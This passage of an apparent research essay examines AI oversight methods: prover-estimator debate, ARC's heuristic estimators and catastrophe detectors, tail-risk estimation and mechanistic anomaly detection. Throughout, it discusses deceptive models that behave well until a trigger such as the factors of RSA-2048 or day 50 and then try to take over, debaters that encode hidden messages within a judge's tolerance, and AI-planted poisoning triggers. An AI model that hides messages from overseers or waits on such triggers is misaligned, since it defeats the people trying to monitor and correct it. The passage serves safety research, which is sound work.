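3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, and a fixed program works out whether the original claim would then be true. On average, Alice gains if Bob's first probability was inconsistent in the direction that Alice named, and loses if it was inconsistent in the other direction.
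5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats with that as the claim.

In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. The game is zero-sum, and the rewards grow each round.

The factoring example shows why Alice no longer benefits from hiding a mistake. Suppose she divides the possible factors below the square root into ten intervals, and neither side has any idea which one contains the factor. Bob assigns probability 0 to the claim that the number is prime. He assigns 90% to each of the ten subclaims that an interval contains no factor, because exactly one of them is false and each is equally likely to be the false one. These answers are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them. If she then picks an interval, says that 90% is too low, and a judge checks the interval, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is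 zero, and it would also be zero if she said "too high".

### The stability condition

Bob could try the same trick against an honest argument. Suppose a true claim depends on ten steps, all correct. Bob again says that exactly one is false and gives each step a probability of 90%. These probabilities are consistent with calling the claim false, but each is wrong by only 0.1, so an honest Alice gains only 0.1 by pointing out one of these errors. With several levels of subclaims, Bob could spread the error so thinly that Alice would have almost nothing to gain.

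To prevent this, the protocol requires a stable argument, one that isn't too sensitive to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing. The ten-step argument has ρ = 10, because the errors can all occur on different occasions. If six of nine studies support a drug, the claim that most of them support it changes only if at least two of those six are wrong at the same time, so ρ is 3.

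Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about a debate with d levels of subclaims:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable argument, Alice can be sure of an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can hold Alice's average reward to at most that amount multiplied by the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, plus a small error. This Bob needs more computation than Alice, but the extra amount is limited.

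So if Alice is right 60% of the time, her reward can be limited to about 60% of the honest reward. The second result doesn't require stability. If only unstable arguments are available, the protocol may reject a true answer, but the instability doesn't make it reward false ones.

Stability also determines how much training the protocol needs. With six levels and nine subclaims per level, a debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random would need about 9⁶, or 531,441, repetitions to catch a single mistake. If ρ is 3, the new protocol needs on the order of 3⁶, or 729. But the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and for nine subclaims that factor is about 134 million.

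A further theorem covers the result of training. If Bob always gives nearly the best response to Alice's strategy, and Alice chose it expecting this, then her answers are right with probability greater than 1 − 5ε. But the assumptions must hold on almost every question. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 3 and six levels, Alice must be able to answer the subclaims, and have a stable argument, on all but about 1 in 220,000 questions.

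The first version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, corrected the definition and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

### How often will stable arguments exist?

Stability excludes many ordinary arguments. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes called the technical work impressive but said that it shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She read the condition as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. Her comments addressed the version with the faulty definition, but under the corrected one, an argument that needs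 all q of its steps still has ρ = q, which removes the advantage over checking everything.

Geoffrey Irving agreed with her that the result leaves the practical question open. The condition suits claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence, such as a scientific conclusion supported by many studies. For a software change, Alice could supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if a few of them are weak evidence.

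Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that stable versions exist whenever there are enough independent pieces of evidence, based on John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. They ask whether a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent. ARC's estimator would instead presume independence until someone shows a connection. In a debate, the side that gains from this presumption has no reason to mention a connection, so the other side has to find it.

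### Bob is not ARC's estimator

The two estimators have little in common besides the name. Bob is a trained model that competes in the debate. It only has to give a probability that Alice can't profitably challenge, and doesn't have to derive it from anything. ARC describes its own estimator as a "hypothetical algorithm", a fixed program that would calculate its answer from the arguments it received.

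The proof of the second result shows that Bob can give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true answers, on average over the questions. This is a looser standard than accuracy. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly finding a test on which Alice does better than chance and adjusting the probabilities to remove that advantage. Nobody can run this procedure, since each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, and training would have to find one by other means.

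Bob also has to be as capable as Alice. Irving told a reader that the protocol assumes both debaters have access to the same knowledge and methods. A stronger or very different Alice might make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

If ARC's estimator took Bob's place, the existing guarantee wouldn't carry over. The guarantee depends on constructing Bob after Alice has settled on a strategy, but the estimator would be fixed before she chose one. Alice could study it, find subclaims for which its default assumptions fail, and build every argument around them. However, the estimator could revise its probabilities if another debater supplied the missing connection, whereas the protocol gives Bob no way to learn it from anyone. Determining whether that would be enough would require a new theorem.

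### A test with trained models

*When Debate Fails* (2026) describes the first complete attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger commercial models replaced human judgement at the end of each debate. They also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters.

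Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't reliably improve. The prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. In the sample debate Guan and Hou print, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level.

Guan and Hou say that this doesn't refute the protocol. They argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and not just from the small scale. Their evidence for this mismatch is weak. By their own measurements, the prover barely changed from its starting point, so the debates hardly tested what happens when a prover pursues the rewards. The debates were also shallow, and none of the questions had a deliberately hidden mistake. The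 experiment shows that good incentives don't help models that can't yet break a claim into sensible parts.

### Freedom that a correct verdict leaves

Even a judge that always reaches the right verdict leaves debaters some room to pursue other aims. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study an earlier protocol in which one debater reports the probability of each step in a long calculation, and the judge penalises only errors above a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can shift each number slightly to encode a message unrelated to the question. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the debater still wins. Holland and colleagues propose a check for shifts that persist over many rounds, which reduces the amount of information the debater can hide but doesn't eliminate it.

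Some forms of influence that work on people would not work on a heuristic estimator. Tone and framing don't affect its estimates, and if it has the properties ARC wants, neither do the order and repetition of arguments. But the debaters would still choose which explanations to submit, and people might read them afterwards. Many different lists of the correlations in a network lead to the same estimate, so a debater's choice among them could also carry a message.

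### A proof checker as the judge

Selecting which arguments to present does no harm if the judge is a proof checker, because one valid proof settles the question however many arguments the opponent has. The two sides don't need balanced budgets, and the debate can stop as soon as one side produces a proof. The opponent could counter it only by proving the opposite, which is impossible if the rules of logic are consistent.

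With a proof checker as the judge, most debates would have no winner. Let f be a complicated function that assigns 0 or 1 to each whole number, with no visible pattern or bias. Consider the claim that for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N values are 1s. If the values behave like coin flips, the chance that this ever fails is less than 10⁻²⁸. An estimator could accept that argument and be almost certain of the claim. Christiano and colleagues think a proof would need some special structure in f. If f has none, the claim is true but unprovable, and a proof checker would return a question mark to both sides however long they argued. They suspect this is the usual situation, and that proofs seem common because mathematicians choose subjects where they can find them.

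A heuristic estimator could always give an answer, but the answer would never be final because a new argument could change it. For example, the heuristic argument that there are infinitely many prime pairs (x, x + 1) would win a debate until the opponent pointed out that one of the two numbers is always even. If the opponent didn't think of this in time, the wrong verdict would stand. A proof checker's verdict, by contrast, doesn't depend on how well the losing side argued.

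A judge could use both proofs and heuristic arguments. If the estimator respects proofs, a debater could submit a proof and settle the question as firmly as with a proof checker. The judge would then use heuristic arguments only for what the proofs left open. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar division for future versions of their own protocol, though they haven't worked out the details. Debaters would have to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, which depend on every step being right, and would use probabilities for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. If a result depended on a heuristic argument, anyone relying on that result would still need to know how many arguments each side was allowed and how hard each side had searched for them.

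## Which questions could such a judge decide without relying on human judgement?

A machine judge could decide questions about mathematics and about programs whose code and inputs are fully specified. It couldn't decide by itself whether an AI system is safe or a policy is fair. A heuristic estimator accepts only formally defined quantities, so people first have to choose a quantity to stand for "safe" or "fair". If two debaters disagree about that choice, calculating the quantity exactly won't settle their dispute.

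### Turning a worry into a quantity

Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) works through the question "how often will this model cause a catastrophe?" for an imaginary engineering assistant. A user describes a project x, and the model M suggests an action M(x). The catastrophe detector C outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. If the project descriptions come from a distribution D, the quantity to estimate is

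P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

Once M, C and D are all programs, this probability has a definite value.

The model is the easiest of the three to specify, because its weights are a list of numbers and its operations are known exactly. Specifying it becomes harder when the model uses tools. A Python interpreter is also a program, so the estimator could include it in the calculation, but nobody has a formula for the results of a web search or a person's reply to an email. Hilton agrees that a practical method would have to cover models that run code and read the results, and calls this "scarily ambitious".

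Choosing a simple enough event can remove human judgement almost entirely. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the event is a model giving a particular rare token the highest score. Anyone can check whether this happened, but the answer is of little interest in itself.

### The detector

To detect real harms, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would by default use a weaker AI system that people trust. ARC would let this detector spend longer on each action than the stronger model does, question the stronger model about every part of the action, run experiments to test the answers, and flag anything it didn't understand. This would be too slow to do for every output in everyday use, so developers would want an estimate instead.

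Such a detector depends on human judgement. Its developers probably trained it on human writing and human ratings of its answers, so it reproduces those people's views about harm, including their mistakes. The developers also have to decide which harms count. ARC calls behaviour "catastrophic" only if it must never happen, such as destroying all life on Earth, and doesn't count a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

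The detector can fail in two ways. First, a much smarter model may know of harmful actions that the detector can't recognise at all. A detector that recognised only one harmful action in a thousand would still help, because the estimated rate would be a thousand times too low but would still show that something is wrong. Second, some harmless actions may fool the detector, as slightly altered pictures fool image classifiers. If well-behaved models produce such actions more often than deceptive models take harmful ones, the estimate won't distinguish the two. In 2024 ARC hadn't prioritised building better detectors, because it thought the estimation was more likely to fail.

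In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, who had left ARC that January. Matolcsi points out a further assumption, that people who trust a weak model's short answers can also trust what it concludes after a very long chain of reasoning and many discussions with copies of itself. They may have no grounds for doing so.

A good detector still wouldn't settle what a model should do when no catastrophe threatens. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists "something to align to" among the pieces ARC still needs. He means a mathematically defined function, even one that is slow to compute, that scores how good a model's outputs or the resulting state of the world are. No short set of rules has ever captured morality well, so current proposals rely on human judgement. An AI system could defer to what its user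 will think later, or to a guess about what an idealised version of the user would think.

Winer prefers a modest version, in which the system helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to their future selves. The system would have to improve the world without influencing how the user judges it, because persuading someone that things are going well may be easier than making them go well. He thinks ARC's tools could train a model towards either goal if they worked at all, but calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. In both proposals, the formal quantity is a prediction of human judgement.

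### The inputs

The distribution D is difficult because nobody can write down a formula for what people will ask an AI system next year. ARC's 2024 post suggests adding random noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, the distribution includes every possible catastrophic input, but most of what it produces is nonsense that no user would type.

It also suggests using a red team, a group of testers who search for harmful inputs. Once the testers have written their method as a program that turns random choices into inputs, it defines a distribution over those inputs. An estimator could then calculate how likely the method is to produce a catastrophic input, even if the testers never find one.

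A third option is a generator, an AI model that turns random bits into realistic inputs. This makes D fully formal, but the generator learned from text that people wrote, so its weights implicitly encode facts about human behaviour. An estimator that has to explain everything would have to explain the generator too, and would eventually reach facts that are true only because people write in a certain way. In a discussion of Matolcsi's posts, ARC conceded that no realistic alignment application could avoid this problem.

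The estimator could also learn about D from real examples. Winer describes a case in which the inputs are single numbers from a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. Suppose the variance is 1, the mean is actually 0, and the model fails whenever the input is above 3. The true failure rate is then 0.135%. With 1,000 examples, counting the failures gives a typical error of 86% of the true rate. If the estimator instead uses the examples to estimate the mean and calculates the failure rate from that, the typical error falls to about 10%.

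This works because somebody assumed that the inputs are normally distributed. If very large inputs are more common than that assumption implies, the calculated rate will be too low, and a better estimate of the mean won't fix it. Winer says some prior assumption about the distribution is probably necessary.

### "Barack", then "Obama"

GPT-2, an early language model, tends to continue "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election, the politics that led to it, and everything before that. The network didn't have to learn any of this history, only that "Obama" often follows "Barack". ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity, meaning that it has to be learned from examples and could not be derived by analyzing the model's computation.

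Matolcsi worries about how much an explanation may assume. If it may assume that "Obama" follows "Barack", perhaps it may also assume that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, since anyone can observe both patterns. But assuming good behaviour without explaining it would defeat the purpose of the explanation, because a model might behave well in tests only to gain power later. When Matolcsi was at ARC, the group was willing to treat even some logical facts as regularities, such as a queen being worth about nine pawns in chess.

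In 2026, Paul Christiano said that ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely computational. For example, the value of a queen in chess follows from the rules and the programs playing, so an estimator should be able to calculate how much losing the queen lowers a program's chance of winning. An explanation can take facts as given only if they concern data from an unknown source, and simpler facts are better.

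On this view, "Obama follows Barack" is acceptable because it is simple and takes up a tiny part of the model's weights, whereas "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. No sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis about the data, even though a data source could make it true, for instance by discarding every input on which the model would misbehave. Christiano wants a long list of simple facts from which the estimator can derive how well the model performs.

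Some data have no simple description. A table of values filled in at random, for example, can only be memorised. Christiano thinks the parts of a model that matter for safety are different, because planning and inference are computations, so there is something to explain.

This is a good answer to the worry as Matolcsi put it, but ARC hasn't tested it. Christiano says ARC could test it fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't yet do. ARC also has to decide which facts about the data to learn, and it plans to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, since the model learned its own facts by reducing that loss.

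Facts about other agents are harder to judge. We expect to find food in a shop tomorrow because the staff are competent and filling the shelves is their job. This kind of explanation is reasonable, and we can't do without it in a world full of agents. But if an AI system is guarding a diamond, the explanation "the cameras will show a diamond because a competent system has the job of making them show one" is equally true if the system steals the diamond and tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never found out how much of this reasoning ARC would allow. Christiano accepts that if an AI system builds another one to do its work, both people and the first system will be unsure whether the new one is aligned. ARC's method is meant to align the systems that people train now, and it offers no guarantee about their successors.

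### When an AI system wrote the data

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lets its estimators use samples to learn about the world, but not about a model. ARC's Winer justifies this by arguing that training may have optimised a model's weights to fool people, but nothing has optimised nature to do so. In a footnote, he makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants harmful examples.

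That exception may be large because of text from AI systems. If the inputs are messages from other AI agents, or web pages that a language model wrote, the source of the data includes weights that training has optimised, so Winer's reason for trusting samples doesn't apply.

Suppose an AI system puts a certain phrase into one message in 100 million, and the phrase causes another model to misbehave. A sample of a million messages has a 99% chance of missing it. Human writers also produce rare phrases, but they have no reason to pick the one that triggers the model, so the presumption of independence is reasonable for them. It is wrong for an AI system that knows the trigger. Christiano's preference for simple facts doesn't help, because "some messages contain this phrase" is a very simple fact about the data.

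The natural remedy is to treat the system that wrote the messages as part of the computation and analyse its weights too. A developer could do this for its own models, though under ARC's plan it would also need a record of their training. It would rarely have the weights or the training record of a competitor's model. When nobody knows who or what wrote a text, the estimator can only sample. Winer's argument is therefore strong for data from physical measurements or from people with no stake in the model, but weakens as AI systems write more of what other AI systems read.

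### Low probability estimation

ARC has two proposals for using explanations without first defining every possible harm. One is low probability estimation, which multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for a rare catastrophe, as in the earlier example of three one-in-a-million conditions. ARC's 2024 post describes a hypothetical detector that flags an action only if it is extreme in all of 20 respects. If the model has a feature for each respect, and each feature is active on one input in a hundred, multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰.

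The detector doesn't have to recognise every harm, because a deceptive model should stand out on the harms the detector does recognise. A well-behaved model could produce a complicated harmful plan only by accident, which is almost impossible. A deceptive model would carry out such a plan when it detected an opportunity, and it will occasionally misclassify a test as one. If this happens once in a trillion tests, testers will probably never see it, but an estimator only has to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² for the deceptive model from something like 10⁻⁴⁰ for the well-behaved one.

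Rates this low can matter in practice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. At a billion queries a day, a one-in-a-trillion failure happens about once every three years.

An estimate this small may be much smaller than its own error. The matching sampling principle, ARC's conjecture that analysis can do as well as sampling, wouldn't prevent this. For a failure with probability 10⁻¹⁸ and the computing time of a trillion runs, it allows a typical error of 10⁻¹⁵, a thousand times the probability itself. An estimator that always returned zero would stay within that limit. So low probability estimation needs the much larger gains over sampling that ARC hopes for in trained networks.

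Errors can also make a harmless model look dangerous. Suppose a network calculates a complicated yes-or-no value in one layer, calculates it again in the next, and raises an alarm if the two differ. The two values always match, so the alarm never goes off. But a program that follows the distribution of values from layer to layer may lose the information about how the first value was calculated, treat the two values as independent coin flips, and estimate a 50% chance of an alarm. ARC gives this as one reason why tracking one layer at a time is fundamentally flawed, and would prefer a method that models all the layers together and detects the repeated calculation.

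Other errors come from correlations in the world that the model's weights may not encode. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts, presuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹² that a prompt has all three. If the three always occur together, the true probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

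ARC replies that an estimate only has to reflect as much information as was available to the model, or to the process that trained it. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe whenever its input satisfies a logical formula with 200 clauses of three variables each. Nobody can efficiently count the inputs that satisfy it. If the formula was random, a reasonable estimate of the fraction of inputs that satisfy it is the average for such formulas, (7/8)²⁰⁰ or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². If training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, that estimate could be far too low. But then the training process contained the information needed to correct the estimate, and an estimator that followed training could use it too.

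Matolcsi finds this position reasonable but says he never understood what it means for a model, or for training, to "know" a probability. He also notes that the position limits what the method can do. A company that wants to know how often its chatbot will insult customers needs the real frequency, which the model may have no information about.

### Triggers that no distribution contains

A deceptive model might also wait for a signal that is almost impossible to produce by chance. An old example of Christiano's uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The model behaves well until it sees the two primes in its input, then tries to take over. No publicly known method can feasibly find the primes, although checking them takes only one multiplication. A random number of the right length has a chance of around 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of them. A perfect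 estimator would report a catastrophe rate about that low, which is below any threshold a developer might set, and training to lower it further would have no effect. The model would still be dangerous, because somebody may one day publish the primes.

ARC acknowledges the problem. Hilton's partial answer is that testers might be able to define a distribution without producing a single example from it. They could ask about "inputs that a certain hash function turns into a long string of zeros", even though nobody can find one. They could also ask how the model behaves on inputs that contain two factors of RSA-2048. The estimated rate would then be high, and developers could train against it. But somebody has to think of RSA-2048 first, and a model could use endless other signals.

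ARC's fuller answer is that the estimator should learn whatever the model has learned about its future inputs. If the model has learned to expect the primes among those inputs, the estimate should reflect that. Matolcsi objects that this is close to ARC's original problem of finding out what a model has learned when it has an incentive to hide it. As far as he knew in 2025, ARC had no specific method for doing this.

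### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The other proposal from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs only examples of good behaviour, not a detector. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In every training example, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers find an explanation π of why the model predicts a diamond in these examples. When the model predicts a diamond for a new plan of action, a program checks whether π still accounts for the prediction.

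If a thief swapped the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video, the cameras would show the same picture. The usual explanation, that a stable object keeps reflecting light in the same way, would fail because the object had changed. The check can detect this even if nobody has thought of fakes.

Choosing the examples requires human judgement. Somebody has to confirm that the diamond was in the vault each time, because otherwise the program would learn to classify theft as normal. In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Mark Xu of ARC said he assumes a set of examples in which the AI system does nothing bad.

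A more serious problem is false alarms, since new situations often have new explanations. Matolcsi imagines a thief who attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and a guardian AI that builds its own swarm to stop them. The diamond stays in the vault, but for an unusual reason. Xu gives a more ordinary example, in which a model trained only on data from before 2024 encounters dates with a new year.

Xu replies by separating two cases. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, the program can flag anything that wasn't among them. With a million examples, false alarms should occur on about one in a million inputs, which is still about a thousand a day for a system that answers a billion queries a day. More examples would lower the rate. If the inputs come from a different distribution, he hopes the program will respond to the kind of reasoning and not to the details. For example,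 a model shouldn't cause an alarm when it uses the same method to add larger numbers than before.

The other problem arises with a model that was deceptive throughout training. Filan's example is a model that plans every morning to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 it is still following the same plan, so its reason for acting seems unchanged. Matolcsi makes the same point about any model that always does whatever will gain it the most power.

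Xu answers that an explanation of the model's good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check "is it before day 50?" was always true. On day 50 it becomes false, and the program should flag the change without needing to know what the model will do next. This deals well with Filan's example, but strengthening the method against deception in this way makes false alarms worse, because the program has to flag anything that was constant in training and then changes, including the date passing into a new year.

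Matolcsi describes another ARC idea for telling tampering from honest work. If we remove half of an honest guard's actions, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will show that it is gone. If we remove half the actions of a system that is tampering with the cameras, one may show a diamond while another shows an empty vault. The program would therefore look for subsets of a plan that lead to contradictory predictions. A plan with 40 actions has about a trillion subsets, though a clever search might not need to try them all. ARC had no solution for a thief who also attacks the cameras, because removing half of an honest guard's actions could then leave some cameras undefended and make the guard look like the tamperer.

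Finding an anomaly also doesn't settle what to do about it. The 2022 post suggests shutting the system down and retraining it on the flagged case. This isn't enough if a brief shutdown would be disastrous, or if people can't tell what the right behaviour was.

"Anomaly" has an exact meaning in the special case where people have a slow model they trust and want a faster one that gives the same answers. An anomaly is then any input on which the two models disagree, and the program has to detect it in about the time the fast model takes. Matolcsi doubts that the task is much easier in this case. For example, the slow model could be a chess program that searches every possible continuation, and the fast one a neural network. The two may nearly always choose the same move without sharing any steps that could explain why.

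*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested many detectors based on models' internal features. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on all of them. These detectors didn't use heuristic arguments, so the results are little evidence about ARC's version, which doesn't exist yet. Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, and that ARC had mostly put it aside while studying why models achieve low loss.

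### From questions it could take to questions it couldn't

The examples below are ordered from questions that are already formal to questions with no agreed formal version. Deciding the early ones still requires a good enough estimator, and in several cases nobody has built one.

1. **How many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1,000N, when N is one billion?** This needs no human judgement beyond trust in the estimator. Christiano and colleagues estimate about 1,000 and are quite confident that the number is between 500 and 2,000, though a proof might require an impossible amount of checking.
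2. **How often does a particular small language model rank "tree" as the next word, if its input is a random string of words from a fixed list?** The weights and the list define the answer completely.
3. **How much does losing its queen reduce one chess program's chance of beating another?** The rules and the two programs define this too, once someone has chosen the starting positions.
4. **How often will a given detector flag a given model's outputs on inputs from a given generator?** The judge could take this question as it stands. People's judgement is already inside the detector and the generator.
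5. **How often will the model cause a catastrophe among real users next year?** The judge would also need samples of real requests, an assumption about how requests will change, and somebody's assurance that the detector recognises the harms that matter.
6. **Did the model give this answer for the usual reason?** People would have to supply trustworthy examples, and nobody has yet defined "the usual reason" precisely enough for a program to check.
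7. **Will a higher minimum wage reduce employment?** A judge could calculate what a given economic model predicts. Whether that model describes the actual economy depends on evidence that no amount of calculation can supply.
8. **Is the higher minimum wage fair?** A judge could estimate how much of the gain would go to the poorest tenth of households. Someone who thinks fairness is about the freedom to agree on a wage would reject that measure, and the judge has no way to choose between the two definitions.
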